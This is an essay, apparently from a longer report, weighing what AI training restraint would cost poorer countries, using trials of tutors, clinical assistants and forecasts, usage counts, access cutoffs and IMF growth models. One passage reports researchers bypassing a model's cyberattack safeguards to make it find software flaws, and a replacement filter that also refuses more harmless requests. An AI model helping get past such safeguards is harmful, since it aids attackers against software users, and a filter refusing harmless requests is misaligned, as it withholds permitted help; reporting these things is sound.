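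Access to an AI tutor does not guarantee that pupils learn more. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that American pupils with an AI tutor built into Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, gained about as much as pupils do from the exercises alone. The median pupil sent the tutor a message on only a third of the days they practised. Pupils can also use a chatbot too much. De Simone and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye in which a language model helped with mathematics but could harm learning when pupils relied on it for answers. Instructions that made it behave like a tutor gave better results. The classes in Sierra Leone and Nigeria had a teacher to prevent both problems, and some of the benefit probably came from the teacher.

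### What a pupil's progress costs

The Nigerian programme cost about $48 per pupil on average, but only $9 for each additional pupil. English scores rose by 0.24 standard deviations, so each tenth of a standard deviation cost $20 per pupil on average and about $4 per additional pupil. Copilot was free, so none of the money paid for the model. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year would cost $124 per pupil. Malawi's government spends roughly $240 per citizen in total, so even a cheap programme of this kind would be a big commitment there.

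Estimating income from test scores takes more assumptions. Nigeria has no data on how test scores affect pay, so De Simone and colleagues use Kenya's and estimate that pupils would earn 14 percent more over a 40-year working life. Discounted at 3 percent a year, this is worth between $7,767 and $12,517 per pupil, or 161 to 260 times the cost. The trial ended too soon to show whether the pupils kept what they had learned, but if only a tenth of the gain lasted, the return would still be at least 16 times the cost.

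If employers simply give the better jobs to whoever speaks the best English, one pupil's higher wage would be partly another's loss, and the country as a whole would gain less than this sum implies. A trial with a few hundred pupils can't detect this effect.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. It reads what the officer types and automatically comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

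Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the assistant in 16 clinics between April and July 2025, using the May 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with it and 51 to work without it, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. But the clinics supplied very unequal numbers of patients to each group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the trial estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

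The trial did find better decisions in the clinical notes. A panel of experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and was more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had used AI Consult. An earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Those figures also measure the care clinicians gave rather than patients' health, and most primary care patients recover whether or not the notes are good. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the later trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, so its disappointing main result did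 not come from a hostile sceptic or a company with a product to sell.

Running the model cost four cents per patient. If the central estimate is right, that works out at

$0.04 ÷ 0.005 = $8

for each treatment failure avoided. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, more than the model cost. If every Malawian saw a clinician once a year, four cents a visit would come to about $840,000, a trivial sum even for Malawi's government. The expensive part would be what Penda already had, which is a computer in every consulting room, electronic records and a reliable connection. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly. A rural clinic without such checks might gain more from the assistant, if it could get it to work at all.

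LUMS, a university in Lahore, describes a smaller trial in which 58 doctors in Pakistan scored 71 percent for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4o and 43 percent with conventional resources. That is a large difference, but the trial measured reasoning rather than patients' health, and the Kenyan trial shows that much of such an effect can disappear by the time patients' health is measured.

### Advice for shopkeepers and farmers

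In 2023, researchers recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, including food sellers, farmers and people who ran car washes, and gave half of them an adviser that used GPT-4 and answered over WhatsApp. Four-fifths had never used a generative AI tool before, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The trial ran from May to November.

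On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that owners whose firms were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions. This was a single trial of an old model, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone benefits from access to AI.

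Narrow AI is suited to forecasting the monsoon. Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to decide how much land to prepare and what to sow before they know when the rain will come. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* summarises a trial in 250 villages. Researchers gave 497 households in 100 villages a forecast about 40 days before the rains, and gave nothing to 495 households in another 100 villages. In the remaining 50 villages, they offered insurance instead.

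Farmers who learned from the forecast that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted 22 percent less land, and those who learned it would come earlier planted 21 percent more. Households with the forecast spent about 7 percent more on food, or roughly 90 cents per person a month, and an overall index of their welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. The forecast was unusually accurate that year. In tests on the past fifty years, it was right about 73 percent of the time, so the benefit in a typical year may well be smaller.

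The forecast came from a German climate institute, and J-PAL does not describe it as AI, so the trial measures the value of a good forecast, whether or not AI produced it. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha, where some farmers got a text message and a voice call and others got only the text. The comparison can measure the effect of adding a call but not the effect of the forecasts, because both groups received them.

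Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that 31 to 52 percent of farmers in telephone surveys said they had changed their planting. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have changed it anyway. The case for AI forecasts is still reasonable, because farmers respond to forecasts in general. The Innovation Commission (2025), a group at the University of Chicago, counts six rigorous trials and finds that farmers changed their behaviour in five.

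### Would these benefits survive a cap on training?

Every model in these trials already exists, so even the strictest draft treaty would let people keep using it. The monsoon forecasts are even less at risk from such a treaty. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested six AI weather models on the Indian monsoon, choosing ones with open code or public data. Weather models are also small. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a well-known 2023 model, in about four weeks on 32 of its own chips. That took roughly 10²² FLOP, around the level at which the strictest draft starts to require approval.

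Freedom to use a model helps little if its owner retires it, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025. But several open-weight models now outperform GPT-4, so a school in Benin City could very likely repeat the Nigerian programme with one of them and get at least as good a result, although its computer lab would have to rent or buy the hardware to run it.

Some of the gain in schools doesn't depend on general AI. De Simone and colleagues list earlier trials of software that adapts exercises to each pupil. One in India produced larger gains in mathematics than Gemini did in Sierra Leone, though over four and a half months rather than eight weeks. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, with about 500 pupils in Ghana (*Effective and Scalable Math Support*). Those in the treatment group had a phone for an hour a week to practise by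 themselves.

| Trial and year of publication | Software | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2019 | Adaptive exercises, no large language model | 0.37 in mathematics, 0.23 in Hindi |
| Ghana, 2024 | Rori | 0.36 in mathematics |
| Nigeria, 2025 | Copilot with GPT-4 | 0.24 in English |
| Sierra Leone, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.26 in mathematics |

These trials differ in length, subject, pupils and tests, so comparing their results doesn't show which software is best. But the gains don't rise from the top of the table to the bottom, as they should if the quality of the model mattered most. The practical advantage of general AI is that nobody has to write and grade thousands of exercises first, which makes a tutor for a new subject much cheaper to set up. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a larger planned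 trial of Rori, which should show whether the Ghanaian result holds in other kinds of school.

### What a newer model adds

These trials compared AI with no AI, but restraint would deny people only the improvement that later models bring. A clinic without AI could still get the full benefit of existing models if somebody paid for the computers.

No published trial in a poorer country seems to have measured how much more a newer model helps than an older one. A trial in Sierra Leone came close only because Google updated Gemini partway through, so pupils used version 2.5 Pro for six weeks and version 3.0 Pro for the last three. But every class switched on the same day, and the pupils took only one test afterwards, so nobody can tell which version helped them learn more. Google says it deliberately chose not to focus on a particular generation of the model.

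The best evidence comes from office work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks and one of 13 language models to help with them. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of the improvement to larger amounts of training compute and 44 percent to better methods, which makes it possible to estimate roughly what different kinds of restraint would cost. If an hour's task keeps getting faster at this rate, then after t years it takes

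60 × e^(−0.083 × s × t) minutes,

where s is the share of progress that the restraint allows to continue.

| Over the next five years | Time for a task that takes an hour today |
|---|---|
| Compute and methods both improve (s = 1) | 40 minutes |
| Compute stays fixed, methods improve (s = 0.44) | 50 minutes |
| Neither improves (s = 0) | 60 minutes |

On these figures, a five-year halt that included a research ban would mean that each such task took an office worker about 20 minutes longer than it would without the halt. With a cap on compute alone, the difference would be about 10 minutes. The calculation treats compute and methods as separate, although researchers need plenty of compute to find new methods. It also assumes that the past trend continues, but recent progress has been fast enough that the trend could easily underestimate future gains.

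An older experiment suggests that less skilled people could lose more. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, again with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3 percent faster, and the gains were four times larger for the less skilled. In Sierra Leone and in the Kenyan business trial, however, stronger users gained most. The difference is probably because a model can translate a paragraph for someone who translates badly, but a pupil still has to learn and a shopkeeper still has to choose which advice to follow. A better model would therefore help weaker users most in work that it can do for them.

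At Penda, better advice would not have helped much unless the clinicians followed it. Reviewers rated 92 percent of 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings as safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of cases, and the reviewers thought 72 percent of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Training the clinicians might therefore help patients more than developing another model. But the review covered only the warnings the assistant gave, not the illnesses it missed, and a better model might catch some of those. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and call their result a "temporal benchmark". The Nigerian team also expects better models to achieve more at lower cost.

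One reason nobody has tested this properly is that it takes a much bigger trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with the usual standard of proof, researchers need about

15.7 ÷ d²

pupils in each group. For a difference of 0.25, roughly the benefit of having a tutor at all, that is about 250. If the newer model added a further 0.05, they would need about 6,300 in each group, and more still if whole classes had to use the same version.

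Language could make the difference much larger. Pupils in Sierra Leone and Nigeria and clinicians in Kenya all worked in English, which the models already handled well. A model that writes poor Chichewa is nearly useless to a Malawian child who reads only Chichewa, so the first model to write it well would give that child the whole benefit of a tutor. A government or charity could achieve some of this improvement by adapting an existing open-weight model, which even the strictest draft permits up to a limit. No published trial has yet tested such an adapted model with a class of Malawian pupils.

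## How much access poorer countries have, and who can withdraw it

Most people in the poorest countries could not use an AI tutor or clinical assistant outside a trial, because they have no electricity or no internet connection. Many more people could in India or Brazil, usually through a foreign company's servers. How much either group would lose under a treaty depends on how many of them use AI now and how likely they would be to keep it without one.

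### Counting users

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* has the broadest count of users, defined as people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. Microsoft estimates the number by adjusting activity records from its own software for each country's devices, internet use and population, a method outlined in its *Global AI adoption in 2025*. People in poorer countries mostly go online by phone, so those countries' figures rely heavily on the adjustment. Someone who asked one question also counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

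凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the latest edition of Microsoft's report, says the gap in AI adoption between the Global North and the Global South widened from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 to 12.6 in the second. But adoption rates rose by about 5 percent in both groups, so the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's. On these figures, more than two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the South because its population is so much larger.

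AI use varies widely across the Global South. IT-Online reports that 23.1 percent of working-age people in South Africa used AI in the first quarter. In Thailand, the share was 13.4 percent in the second quarter, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* put some of the least developed countries below 10 percent.

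*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a 2025 paper by World Bank researchers, estimates ChatGPT use by country income group from visits to its website. This method misses people who use only the phone app or another chatbot, and it understates chatbot use in upper-middle-income countries because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. Still, the estimate for low-income countries is only 0.7 percent of internet users, or fewer than two people in a thousand, since only about a quarter of the population is online.

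Anthropic measures use of its assistant, Claude, with an index that divides each country's share of use by its share of working-age people. An index of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Study | What it measures | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | Working-age people who use generative AI | Global North 28.8% | Global South 16.2% |
| World Bank, April 2025 | Internet users who use ChatGPT | High income 24% | Upper-middle 5.8%, lower-middle 4.7%, low 0.7% |
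| Anthropic, September 2025 | Claude use relative to population | Singapore 4.6, Canada 2.9 | Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27, Nigeria 0.2 |

Claude's usage records show how much people use it as well as whether they do, though they cover only one product and place people who hide their location in the wrong country. Anthropic found that 1 percent more income per person went with 0.7 percent more use, so a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much. By January 2026 the gap between richer and poorer countries was neither narrowing nor widening, according to the passage that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes. Anthropic (2026) also reports that coursework's share of use is highest in the poorest countries, so students there might be the first to notice if the service stopped.

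### Barriers that restraint would leave in place

Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connection or computing they need to use AI. About 65 percent of people in the least developed countries are offline, according to *Ensuring AI benefits everyone is key to development in the global South*, from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Neither stopping nor releasing the next model would change who is connected. An offline villager can still benefit through a clinical officer or farm adviser who has a connection, but someone has to pay for the officer or adviser too.

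The price of AI depends only partly on restraint. A typical paid subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is nearly half of an average Malawian's annual income. Free versions exist, but the developer decides how much they include and for how long. In November 2025, for instance, OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of a plan that normally cost ₹399 a month. A treaty would not change the price of a phone or of mobile data, but if it banned research into cheaper methods or limited chip production, it could keep the price of AI higher than it would otherwise be.

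Restraint would most affect how well AI works in poorer countries' languages. Microsoft found that people in Malawi and Laos used AI less than their income and internet access would predict, which it links to the small amount of text available in their languages. AI use grew quickly in Thailand, Japan and South Korea in early 2026, partly because models had become better at Asian languages. Anthropic says it improved Claude in ten Indian languages by collecting better training text. A treaty that stopped new training would prevent such improvements in the large commercial models, and Chichewa speakers in Malawi would have to rely on adaptations of existing models.

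### Who can cut off a user

The developer of an online service such as ChatGPT or Claude can cut off a user at any time, and so can a cloud company that runs the model for the developer. A government with authority over either company can therefore end the user's access within hours, and the user has no copy of the model to keep using.

An organisation can instead rent chips and run an open-weight model on them, but the cloud company can still close the account. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. The refiner went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. War can also interrupt access. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 that interrupted banking,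 payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Customers who run an open-weight model have an advantage when a cloud service is cut off, because they can run the same file on another cloud.

If the organisation owns its chips, it doesn't need continuing consent from anyone abroad. Its own government could still seize them, and under a treaty like the strictest draft, inspectors could shut them down if there were more than sixteen H100s. Otherwise the risk is gradual, because chips fail or become outdated over several years and the owner then needs a foreign supplier willing to sell new ones.

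### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected security partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, while older Claude models stayed available.

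The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the danger look small. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days.

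India is Anthropic's second-largest market. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* mentions a recent agreement to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian software company. These customers lost the newest model but could go back to the one they had used a week earlier. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone can have depended on it, and the direct losses were probably small. A hospital that had built its records around a model for two years would have lost much more.

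Indian officials were concerned about future cutoffs. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised the matter at a summit on AI supply chains in Washington on 25 June. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (ANI, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs." *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Americans had mentioned that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and adding, "I think that was an assurance."

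The American side sounded more guarded. Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, spoke of a "measured approach" to releasing the models. ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reports that five days after Krishnan's remarks, Indian government sources said the United States wanted some restrictions on models before wide distribution. The two positions are compatible, because a government can promise never to withdraw a model and still decide not to release the next one.

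India also began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, the journalist Rakshit Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a $5 billion fund and calls to use more open models.

A second order of this kind could be worse for foreigners. In June American customers lost the models too, which gave them reason to press their government to relent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to the law firm's clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners.

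### Models for selected users

Anthropic had already been holding back an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners Anthropic named were large American companies and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software. Within days, three Indian payments companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, asked for access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

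On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), doesn't name the countries. Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, of which only India is a poorer nation. Panchbhai's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* also includes India but notes that Anthropic has not published the list.

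Yet a month later Krishnan said India was still negotiating for access. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that he wanted to use the model to test the country's critical systems. Perhaps an Indian company had access and the government did not, or the chosen organisations had yet to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Either way, he was asking the American government as well as the company. When the controls on Mythos 5 began to loosen on 26 June, the first organisations to regain access were all American. An Anthropic statement quoted by Fortune (2026) describes them as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

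Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, an attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to share out a dangerous tool, but Malawi's entire banking system serves far fewer people than that. Malawi does benefit when the partners repair software that it also uses, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A Malawian ministry would have to wait for a model that anyone can use before it could check software written specifically for it.

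### What published weights secure

Published weights are a file, and copies of it work without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original or change the licence for later versions, and a government can make it illegal to possess the file, but neither can switch the copies off. This makes open weights valuable to India and worrying to people who want AI restraint. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 within three weeks because every question passed through its own systems, but it could not have done so for a published file.

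A model with a trillion parameters, stored in a compressed form that uses half a byte for each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would download in a little over two days at 20 megabits a second, and it fits in the memory of eight H100s, with some room left for the work itself. At the 2025 price the chips cost about $250,000. Running them all year takes about 88,000 kilowatt-hours, or $13,000 of electricity at 15 cents each, plus staff and a backup supply. If the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time, as Moonshot's first one of this size did, the eight chips can produce

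(8 × 4 × 10¹³) ÷ (2 × 32 × 10⁹ × 1,000) = 5 answers a second,

each of 1,000 tokens. That is 432,000 a day, on the same assumption about chip speed as before. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and can run on a graphics card that costs one or two thousand dollars, so a district hospital could afford it.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, still trail the best public models by a matter of months. If newer models keep cutting the time office tasks take by 8 percent a year, as Merali measured, a user whose model is six months behind needs about two and a half extra minutes for a task that takes an hour with the best one. The same delay could do much more harm to a company defending itself against attackers who have the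 newest model.

A freeze might not narrow the gap. If the limit stopped only the largest training runs, developers of open models could catch up while the leaders waited. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would stop those developers too, because its ceiling is below the compute that today's good models need. Even Apertus, the Swiss model that Stauffacher recommends as a public good, took more than six times the permitted compute. The draft would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, which is enough to train one with 32 billion active parameters on about 520 billion tokens. Those tokens could include answers written by a stronger model, which might close part of the gap if the inspectors approved the method. But companies with stronger unreleased models could release them after the freeze began, which would widen the gap.

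Developers of closed models could also narrow the gap immediately by publishing their weights. They have strong commercial reasons not to, and a treaty meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would probably forbid it.

### Enough good AI

In *Agentic Inequality* (October 2025), Matthew Sharp, Omer Bilgin, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond distinguish three ways people can be unequal in their access to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People can differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Earlier tools mostly helped a person do a task, but agents can bargain and compete directly with other people's agents. They therefore think someone with one mediocre agent may lose out to someone with a thousand excellent ones.

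Microsoft's count covers only the first of these. A Malawian farmer with a free chatbot and a London bank with thousands of agents both count as users. The eight chips above would give each of Malawi's 21 million people one answer about every seven weeks. That could be plenty for a service that clinics use, but it is very little for a whole economy when firms elsewhere run agents all day. An agent also uses far more tokens than a single answer requires.

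A freeze would limit model quality for everyone but leave the gap in how many copies people can run. It might even make that gap more important, because people who can't get a better model can still run more copies of the one they have. Americans would keep a very large advantage because they have far more compute per person than people in poorer countries. That advantage doesn't matter to a nurse who wants to check a dose, because the nurse isn't competing with other people's agents, but it could decide whether an Indian software firm or an American one wins a contract.

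Sharp and his co-authors also think agents could reduce inequality by giving people who could never afford a lawyer or accountant something similar. That requires agents good enough for the job and some way for people to keep their access to them.

### What a permission is worth

Access to a foreign company's service depends on permission that can be withdrawn. The June order took effect the day it arrived, and Indian customers had no say in it. India later obtained an assurance, but it was spoken and is known mainly from the official who received it. The American government also decides who counts as a "trusted partner". India can at least bargain with its large market, while Malawi has nothing comparable to offer.

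A copy of an open-weight model on a country's own chips is close to a secure good, but only for what that model can already do. Whether a better one follows depends on whoever trains and publishes it. That matters for the fairness of restraint, because the future improvements a treaty would take away are ones that poorer countries could not count on. Suppose a service brings the same benefit every year, people discount the future at 5 percent, and there is a constant risk q each year of losing the service for good. It is then worth

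0.05 ÷ (0.05 + q)

of what it would be worth if it were secure. A risk of 5 percent a year halves the value, and 10 percent cuts it to a third. Nobody knows the true risk, and the one large interruption so far ended within three weeks. A country that keeps an open-weight model in reserve loses less when a service ends, so for such a country the discount should be smaller.

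## Economic models and job data: what poorer economies gain and lose

A country that only uses foreign technology depends on other people's permission, but it can still grow rich. Economists disagree about how much a country can grow this way. Some think poorer countries grow mainly by adopting what others have invented. If they are right, AI restraint would hurt these countries by slowing the supply of better tools. Others think people learn more from making things than from using them, which would mean restraint does the most harm by keeping poorer countries out of an industry.

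### Making technology or using it

The case for adoption starts from the fact that most countries invent little of the technology they use. In *International Technology Diffusion*, a 2004 survey of the research, Wolfgang Keller reported that foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of productivity growth in most countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and differences in adoption explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

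Undersea internet cables raised employment by 4 to 10 percent in the African areas they reached, according to research cited in *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff. African countries did not have to invent the cables to benefit from them. The IMF team thinks AI will work the same way, and that what matters is adopting it quickly and broadly rather than being at the frontier.

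The opposing case, the infant-industry argument, is that a new industry starts out worse than its foreign rivals and improves only by producing. Workers take much of what they learn to other firms when they change jobs, so no single firm will pay for all that learning. A government may therefore be right to protect the industry until it can compete.

Réka Juhász used the Napoleonic Wars as a natural experiment in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018). The wars shut British cotton yarn out of some French regions more than others, for reasons unrelated to how well those regions could spin. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and still had more of it decades later. Nathan Lane studied South Korea's 1970s push into steel, ships and chemicals in *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025). The favoured industries grew faster than others, kept their gains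 after the support ended, and helped the firms that bought from them.

Brazil tried something similar in the 1980s, when it reserved its small-computer market for Brazilian firms. Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1995) that these firms improved rapidly, but their computers never matched foreign ones on performance for the price. Brazilian businesses that needed computers therefore paid more for the same performance. AI resembles this case more than it resembles cotton, because foreign AI is improving so fast.

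The two views overlap more than they seem to, because the French spinners and Korean steelmakers learned by producing with foreign inventions. In AI, the nearest equivalent is a firm that builds and sells products based on someone else's model. The number of people who learn matters too. A laboratory that trains large models may employ a few hundred people, and a data centre usually fewer, while contact centres in the Philippines employ well over a million. So even someone who believes in learning by producing might worry less about a cap on training than about what AI does to the office work that poorer countries already export.

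### From tasks to national income

The IMF team estimates AI's effect on Sub-Saharan Africa by multiplying three numbers for each sector of the economy. Exposure is the share of economically relevant tasks that AI can affect. Adoption is the share of firms or workers that use it. The saving is how much cheaper AI makes a task. The team weights each sector by its output relative to GDP and adds up the results:

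productivity gain = sum of (weight × exposure × adoption × saving).

Because the numbers multiply, a country with half the exposure, half the adoption and half the saving gets only an eighth of the gain. Higher productivity also attracts investment, which raises GDP further. If owners of capital receive a share k of national income, then

GDP gain ≈ productivity gain ÷ (1 − k).

Under present conditions, the region's estimated gains over ten years are only 0.2 percent in productivity and 0.4 percent in GDP. About four-fifths of jobs there have little exposure to AI, many of them on farms, and fewer than one in ten people use it. The same method gives Europe a productivity gain of about 1 percent.

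The better-known figure of about 4 percent comes from a scenario in which a great deal goes right.

| Source of the gain | Productivity after ten years (percentage points) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 0.2 | Nothing new |
| Wider use outside farming | 0.3 | AI becomes useful in sectors it now hardly affects |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 | Better electricity, connections and skills |
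| Farming | 0.8 | AI advice reaches farmers and raises yields |
| Total | 2.1 | |

A 2.1 percent productivity gain raises GDP by 4 percent once investment responds, or about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Schindler and colleagues say the high scenario depends on policy.

Restraint would remove only part of the 4 percent. Faster adoption depends mostly on power lines, phone networks and schools. Many of the farming tools the team describes, including advice by text message, already work. Only the 0.3 points from wider use seem to need AI to do things it cannot do yet. If a freeze removed just those points, the region's GDP would be about 0.6 percent lower after ten years than in the high scenario. If it also removed the farming gains, GDP would be about 2 percent lower. A ban on research into cheaper methods would increase either loss, since people adopt cheap tools faster.

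Power cuts do more damage than either. Firms in the region lose an average of 8.4 percent of annual sales to them, according to the same study. Lost sales are not the same as lost GDP, but a government that wanted growth would probably make fixing the grid a higher priority than the next frontier model.

### Why the models favour rich countries

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, another study by IMF staff, cover the whole world. They begin by assuming that AI raises American productivity by either 1.5 or 4.3 percent over ten years. They then scale the gain for each group of countries:

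gain = US gain × (readiness ÷ US readiness) × (exposure ÷ US exposure) × access.

Readiness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure here is the share of jobs whose required abilities overlap strongly with what AI can do. Access equals 1 in the main scenario, meaning everyone can get the technology. The team feeds the results into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment.

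The table compares the readiness and exposure scores with the American ones. The exposure column is approximate because it uses the study's figures for three broad sectors, weighted by each sector's share of output.

| Group | Readiness (US = 1) | Exposure (US = 1) | GDP gain after ten years (low to high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| China | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.2% to 3.5% |
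| Emerging Asia, including India and the Philippines | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.0% to 3.0% |
| Low-income group, including Nigeria and Bangladesh | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.9% to 2.7% |

Malawi falls into a residual group that gains 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Weak readiness accounts for more of the low-income group's gap with the United States than low exposure does, while low exposure is the larger factor for India and the Philippines. The final gains differ less than the scores imply. The low-income group's exposure and readiness scores multiply to about a quarter, yet it gets half the American gain in GDP, probably because trade and investment spread some of the benefit.

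The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also finds that readiness matters a great deal. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) simulates 70 countries, with AI adding 0.5 percent a year to American productivity for a decade. GDP rises by over two percentage points more in rich economies than in emerging ones. If the gap in readiness with the United States halves, that difference falls below one point.

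Both institutions therefore base most of their policy advice on the assumption that a country's gain from AI rises with its readiness. That is plausible, because a clinic without electricity can't use a chatbot. But the IMF's formula makes the gain proportional to the country's readiness score, so doubling the score doubles the benefit. Nobody has shown that this is true of AI. Mobile money gives reason to doubt it, because it spread fastest in African countries that would have scored badly on most indexes of financial development.

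None of these studies models a treaty, but the difference between the IMF's high and low cases gives a rough estimate of its effect, assuming restraint would turn the high case into the low one. Compared with the high case, the United States would lose 3.6 percent of GDP, emerging Asia 2 percent and the low-income group 1.8 percent. The American gain from AI would still exceed the low-income group's, but by 0.9 percentage points instead of 2.7. These models therefore support the complaint that restraint would leave poor people with less, but give little support to the complaint that it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Losing 1.8 percent of income would still matter more to a family in Bangladesh than losing 3.6 percent would to a family in Texas.

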